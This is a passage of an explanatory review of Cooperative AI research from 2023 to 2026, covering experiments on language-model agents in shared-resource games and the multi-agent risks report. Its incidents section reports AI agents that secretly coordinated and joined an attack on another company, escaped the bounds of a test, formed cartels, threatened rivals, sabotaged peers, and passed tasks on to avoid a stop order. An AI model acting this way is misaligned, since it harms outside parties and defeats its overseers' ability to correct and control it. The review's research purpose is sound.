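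The claim that an orchestrator is enough holds for financial analysis but not for Minecraft planning, where a single agent did better than any team. Companies have developed explicit protocols, including MCP and Agent2Agent, but they have so far not used logics of belief and intention, and none of these studies shows that adding one would have improved the results. To test that, researchers would have to give the same models the same tasks and budget, and vary only whether the models wrote free text, used typed messages or followed rules such as those in STEAM. Kim and colleagues came closest, but they varied which agents could talk to each other, not the form or meaning of the messages.

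Dignum and Dignum's points about incentives are further from being tested, because the agents in the maze and scaling experiments shared a goal. In Dignum and Dignum's example, calendar agents compare free hours and then vote on a time. Like Ana's and Ben's assistants, each has an incentive to list only its favourite hour. They suggest requiring each agent to list a minimum number of hours, and they ask whether votes should stay hidden until all the agents have voted, so that none gains by waiting to see the others' votes.

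## How the Cooperative AI agenda changed, 2023 to 2026

Most of the researchers behind the 2020 proposal worked on agents that learn from scratch in simple games. From 2023, more researchers studied language models that companies had already trained, describing a situation in words and observing what the models did. The emphasis also shifted from the gains agents miss when they fail to cooperate to the harm that groups of agents might cause.

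The newer experiments with language-model agents are cheap. Leibo's apple-gathering agents needed 40 million steps of training, whereas Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a small society of agents for between $0.09 and $10.21, depending on the model. Language models can also bargain in English from the start. However, a model's training data may include descriptions of the game it is playing, and results go out of date when companies replace their models.

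### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulator called GovSim to test whether language models could look after a shared resource. Five agents, all using the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good.

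If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month, and each agent gets 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20. But an agent can gain by cheating a little. Suppose Ana's agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, so to refill the lake the group can catch only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, Ana's agent gets 6 tons more than it would have without cheating, and each of the others gets 4 tons less.

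Two other settings, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each setting. The table gives averages for six of the models.

| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Months it lasted | Total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
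| **GPT-4-turbo** | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| **Qwen-110B** | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| **GPT-4** | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| **Llama-3-70B** | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

When the researchers prevented the better models from communicating, overuse rose by a little more than a fifth. Agreements were easily disrupted. When a selfish agent joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of successful runs fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

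Piatti and colleagues thought most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their choices. They added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average across the models tested. They describe the reminder as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also tells the agents the sustainable amount, which may have helped them more than the moral reasoning did. A model that empties the lake may be greedy or bad at the calculation, and GovSim's main score does not distinguish between the two.

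Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the main experiments and confirmed that large models did better than small ones. They also found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the reminder, which fits the view that the reminder mostly makes up for weak reasoning.

### Gifts between strangers

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether agents would help others who could not repay them directly. In their donor game, 12 agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs for 12 rounds, never with the same partner twice. One agent in each pair may give some or all of its units to the other, which receives twice that amount. The donor sees how much the recipient gave in the previous round, along with a short chain of what earlier partners gave. Agents end with an average of 30,720 units if every donor gives away everything,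 compared with 10 if nobody gives. Keeping units is always better in the short run, so giving benefits the donor only if a good reputation brings gifts later.

The six richest agents then move on to the next generation. Six new agents join them after reading the survivors' strategies and writing their own. This is a simplified version of how users might replace AI agents that do badly. The researchers did five runs of ten generations with each of three models.

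Average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly with GPT-4o. The strategies changed too. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40%, while one in the tenth generation planned to start with 62%. In the corresponding GPT-4o examples, the planned opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a certain level of generosity at the start for cooperation to develop, but five runs are too few to establish this.

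They also tried letting donors spend units to destroy some of the recipient's. Claude societies ended up with more units when they had this option, although their agents used it only about once in 1,700 meetings. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause the improvement, or the improvement may have been partly luck. Gemini agents punished one another in about one meeting in seven and ended up with fewer units.

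All the agents in a society used the same model. A model's behaviour can depend on the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* extends earlier research to newer models, and reports that the earlier research found a consistent bias towards cooperation in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o showed no such tendency in the donor game.

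### The Concordia contest

Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe their attempted actions in words, and a language model called the Game Master determines the results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on the 2024 contest that used it. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they could compete only through the code they wrote around it, which might give the agent a memory or do calculations for it.

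The five settings were friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, contestants on a reality show playing games such as Chicken and the Stag Hunt, and workers deciding whether to strike. A strike could raise everyone's wages if enough workers joined, but each worker who joined lost a day's pay.

The Concordia organisers tested agents as both the majority and the minority in groups with unfamiliar agents, as in the Melting Pot contest. High scorers in Melting Pot had sometimes driven unfamiliar agents out. The Concordia organisers mostly chose situations where an agent should do well only by finding gains for both sides. They also included some uncooperative partners to see whether agents could avoid being exploited.

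Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale of 0 to 1 in 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline agent. The average expected score dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes wrote text unrelated to the situation. It was a small model even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of 2026 could do.

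### Agreements that make cooperation pay

Some researchers have since moved from testing whether models cooperate to testing what would make them cooperate. *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that recent models consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas. It compared four remedies: repeating the game, giving agents reputations, letting them hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts with payments that depend on the outcome. Among capable models, contracts and mediators worked best.

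In the game between Ana's and Ben's scheduling assistants, a contract would work much like a fine for cheating, except that the cheating assistant would pay the other one. A mediator could instead promise to play honestly for both assistants if both let it decide for them, and to cheat on behalf of one if the other refuses. An assistant that refuses then gets at most 0, compared with 1 for accepting. Both remedies need someone to enforce them, as Rosenschein and Genesereth's binding deals did in 1985.

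Other researchers are studying institutions that the agents run themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines such institutions in a version of GovSim and cites recent experiments with elected leaders and reputation.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked at help that is costly to the helper. An agent can earn 0.35 by doing its own work, or give that up and pay a price k to discover a danger facing another agent. In one version, the check guarantees a team reward of 1, and the agent receives a share α of it. Checking therefore benefits the agent only if

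α > 0.35 + k.

With k at 0.10 and a share of 0.40, the agent loses 0.05 by checking, although the team as a whole gains 0.55.

The leading models understood these payoffs almost perfectly but acted on them differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always checked when checking would earn it slightly more than it cost, and never when it would earn slightly less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of the cases where it stood to lose, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. These results separate propensity from capability much more clearly than GovSim does. But Fable was far less generous in the full game, where its partner was also a model, checking in only 5.6% of cases at a price of 0.15. A tendency measured in one setting may therefore not appear in another.

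### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", by Hammond and colleagues. Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson, who co-wrote the 2020 proposal, are among its authors, as is Jesse Clifton. The paper gives examples of three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

To study miscoordination, researchers trained one model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built the conflict into the training, the result shows that two sensible conventions can be dangerous together, but not that such conflicts are common.

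One of their examples of conflict comes from an experiment in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even when the simulation began from neutral conditions and peaceful options were available. The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing programs from 2017. In places with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% after the programs were introduced. The increase strongly suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high, possibly without anyone intending it.

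Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can lead to more than one kind of failure.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | A buyer cannot trust a seller's description of a used car, so a good car goes unsold |
| **Network effects** | Small changes in who is connected to whom have large effects | An error spreads as agents pass it on |
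| **Selection pressures** | Competition or training favours harmful behaviour | Users keep the agents that win by exploiting others |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two simple pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they make dangerous threats | An automatic system retaliates after a false alarm |
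| **Emergent agency** | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Models that are safe separately get round a safeguard together |
| **Multi-agent security** | Having many agents creates new weaknesses | A malicious instruction passes from agent to agent |

### The 2020 and 2025 agendas compared

| | 2020 proposal | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | How can agents and people find joint gains? | How might groups of advanced agents cause harm? |
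| **Organised by** | Capabilities agents need, such as communication | Ways of failing, and what leads to them |
| **Cooperation between AI systems** | Beneficial on the whole, with some harm to outsiders | Desirable in some settings and a failure in others |
| **Ideas from** | Game theory, machine learning and social science | The same fields, plus complex systems and security |
| **Typical evidence** | Small games and everyday examples such as traffic | Real events and experiments, many with language models |
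| **Aligning one agent with one person** | A separate field | Outside its scope |

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their report almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems, the main subject of the 2020 proposal. They do not deny those benefits, and present the report as a complement to earlier research.

The change is also smaller than it appears in the table. Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed harmful cooperation, and other agendas of 2020 had dealt with catastrophic risks. The 2025 report made concerns from those other agendas central to Cooperative AI and added examples that were not available in 2020.

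### What the foundation wanted to fund

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gave the highest priority to understanding and evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do when cooperation matters. The foundation was much less likely to fund research on agents with identical goals, because it believed the most important failures occur between agents with different goals. It also preferred research that could help on a very large scale over narrower applications. Its example of a narrower application was coordination between self-driving cars. A self-driving car in traffic had been one of the two main examples in the 2020 proposal.

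In June 2026, a joint call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners shifted the agenda further towards risk. It asked for ways to detect dangerous behaviour in whole populations of agents, stress-test the systems agents use for identity and reputation, and limit collective harm. The 2025 programme still accepted applications to work on tools that help large groups of people reach agreement, but the 2026 call does not include this area.

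In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation also published *New Memo*, a memo on governance based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It recommends standard IDs for agents, tests of how agents behave with other systems, continuous monitoring, incident reports, and incentives such as liability and insurance. Except for the tests, these are mostly measures for governments and companies to introduce, rather than skills for an agent to learn.

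The older interest in joint gains has continued alongside this. In the summer of 2026, the foundation's blog also covered a workshop on AI for democracy and the use of AI representatives in public deliberation.

### Agents that cooperated without permission

When the foundation announced the risk report in February 2025, it wrote that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. By August 2026, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, could discuss real cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026).

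In one case, many OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on a security test found a way to communicate and took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. In another, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs, and that the model had attempted an attack outside the test. In both cases, the agents cooperated with one another against their developers' wishes.

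Anderson points out that some of OpenAI's agents gave their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. They also used other agents' discoveries, so the group could do things that some members might not have managed alone. OpenAI believes one cause was training agents to work under an orchestrator, which may have made them too ready to follow other agents.

He cautions that the case doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse security tasks. The agents that joined in were also probably looking for ways to cheat already, so it is hard to know how much the group corrupted its members and how much it brought together agents that were misbehaving anyway.

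Making agents less cooperative could cause other problems. When Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began threatening rivals and forming illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed that training and some business-specific training. In another experiment, the company gave agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for the same project, and they often sabotaged one another. Anderson concludes that the balance is difficult because training against one kind of failure can encourage another.

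### Alignment and cooperation after the incidents

OpenAI's agents do not fit well into the 2020 proposal's division between vertical problems of alignment and horizontal problems of cooperation. They all had the same principal and cooperated effectively. Their joint welfare went up, if it is measured only by their success at what they were trying to do. The result looks like a failure only when the welfare of OpenAI and Hugging Face is included.

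The case for keeping multi-agent research separate from single-agent alignment is that each agent should have refused to take part in the cheating. An agent that would cheat on its own has an alignment problem, which other researchers already study. Hammond and colleagues follow this reasoning and exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. The foundation's 2025 grant rules also exclude most research on aligning one agent with one person. A small field can get more done if it leaves that problem to others. There is a sign that OpenAI's agents were already trying to cheat, which gives this position some support.

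Anderson's argument gives some reason to revise it. He thinks many safety properties of single agents do not carry over to groups, and he cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction can form a group that does not. In an invented example, Ana tells her agent to stop a task and it obeys, but it has already passed the task to a second agent that nobody has told to stop. If training agents to work in teams also makes them join in one another's misconduct, then the training changes their preferences, and researchers can't take those preferences as given while they improve cooperation.

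Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same tasks alone and in groups. If the agents misbehaved equally often in both settings, better tests of single agents would be enough to find the problem. If they misbehaved more in groups, developers would have to test groups before releasing the agents. Anderson found very few such tests in the safety documents that developers publish with their models.
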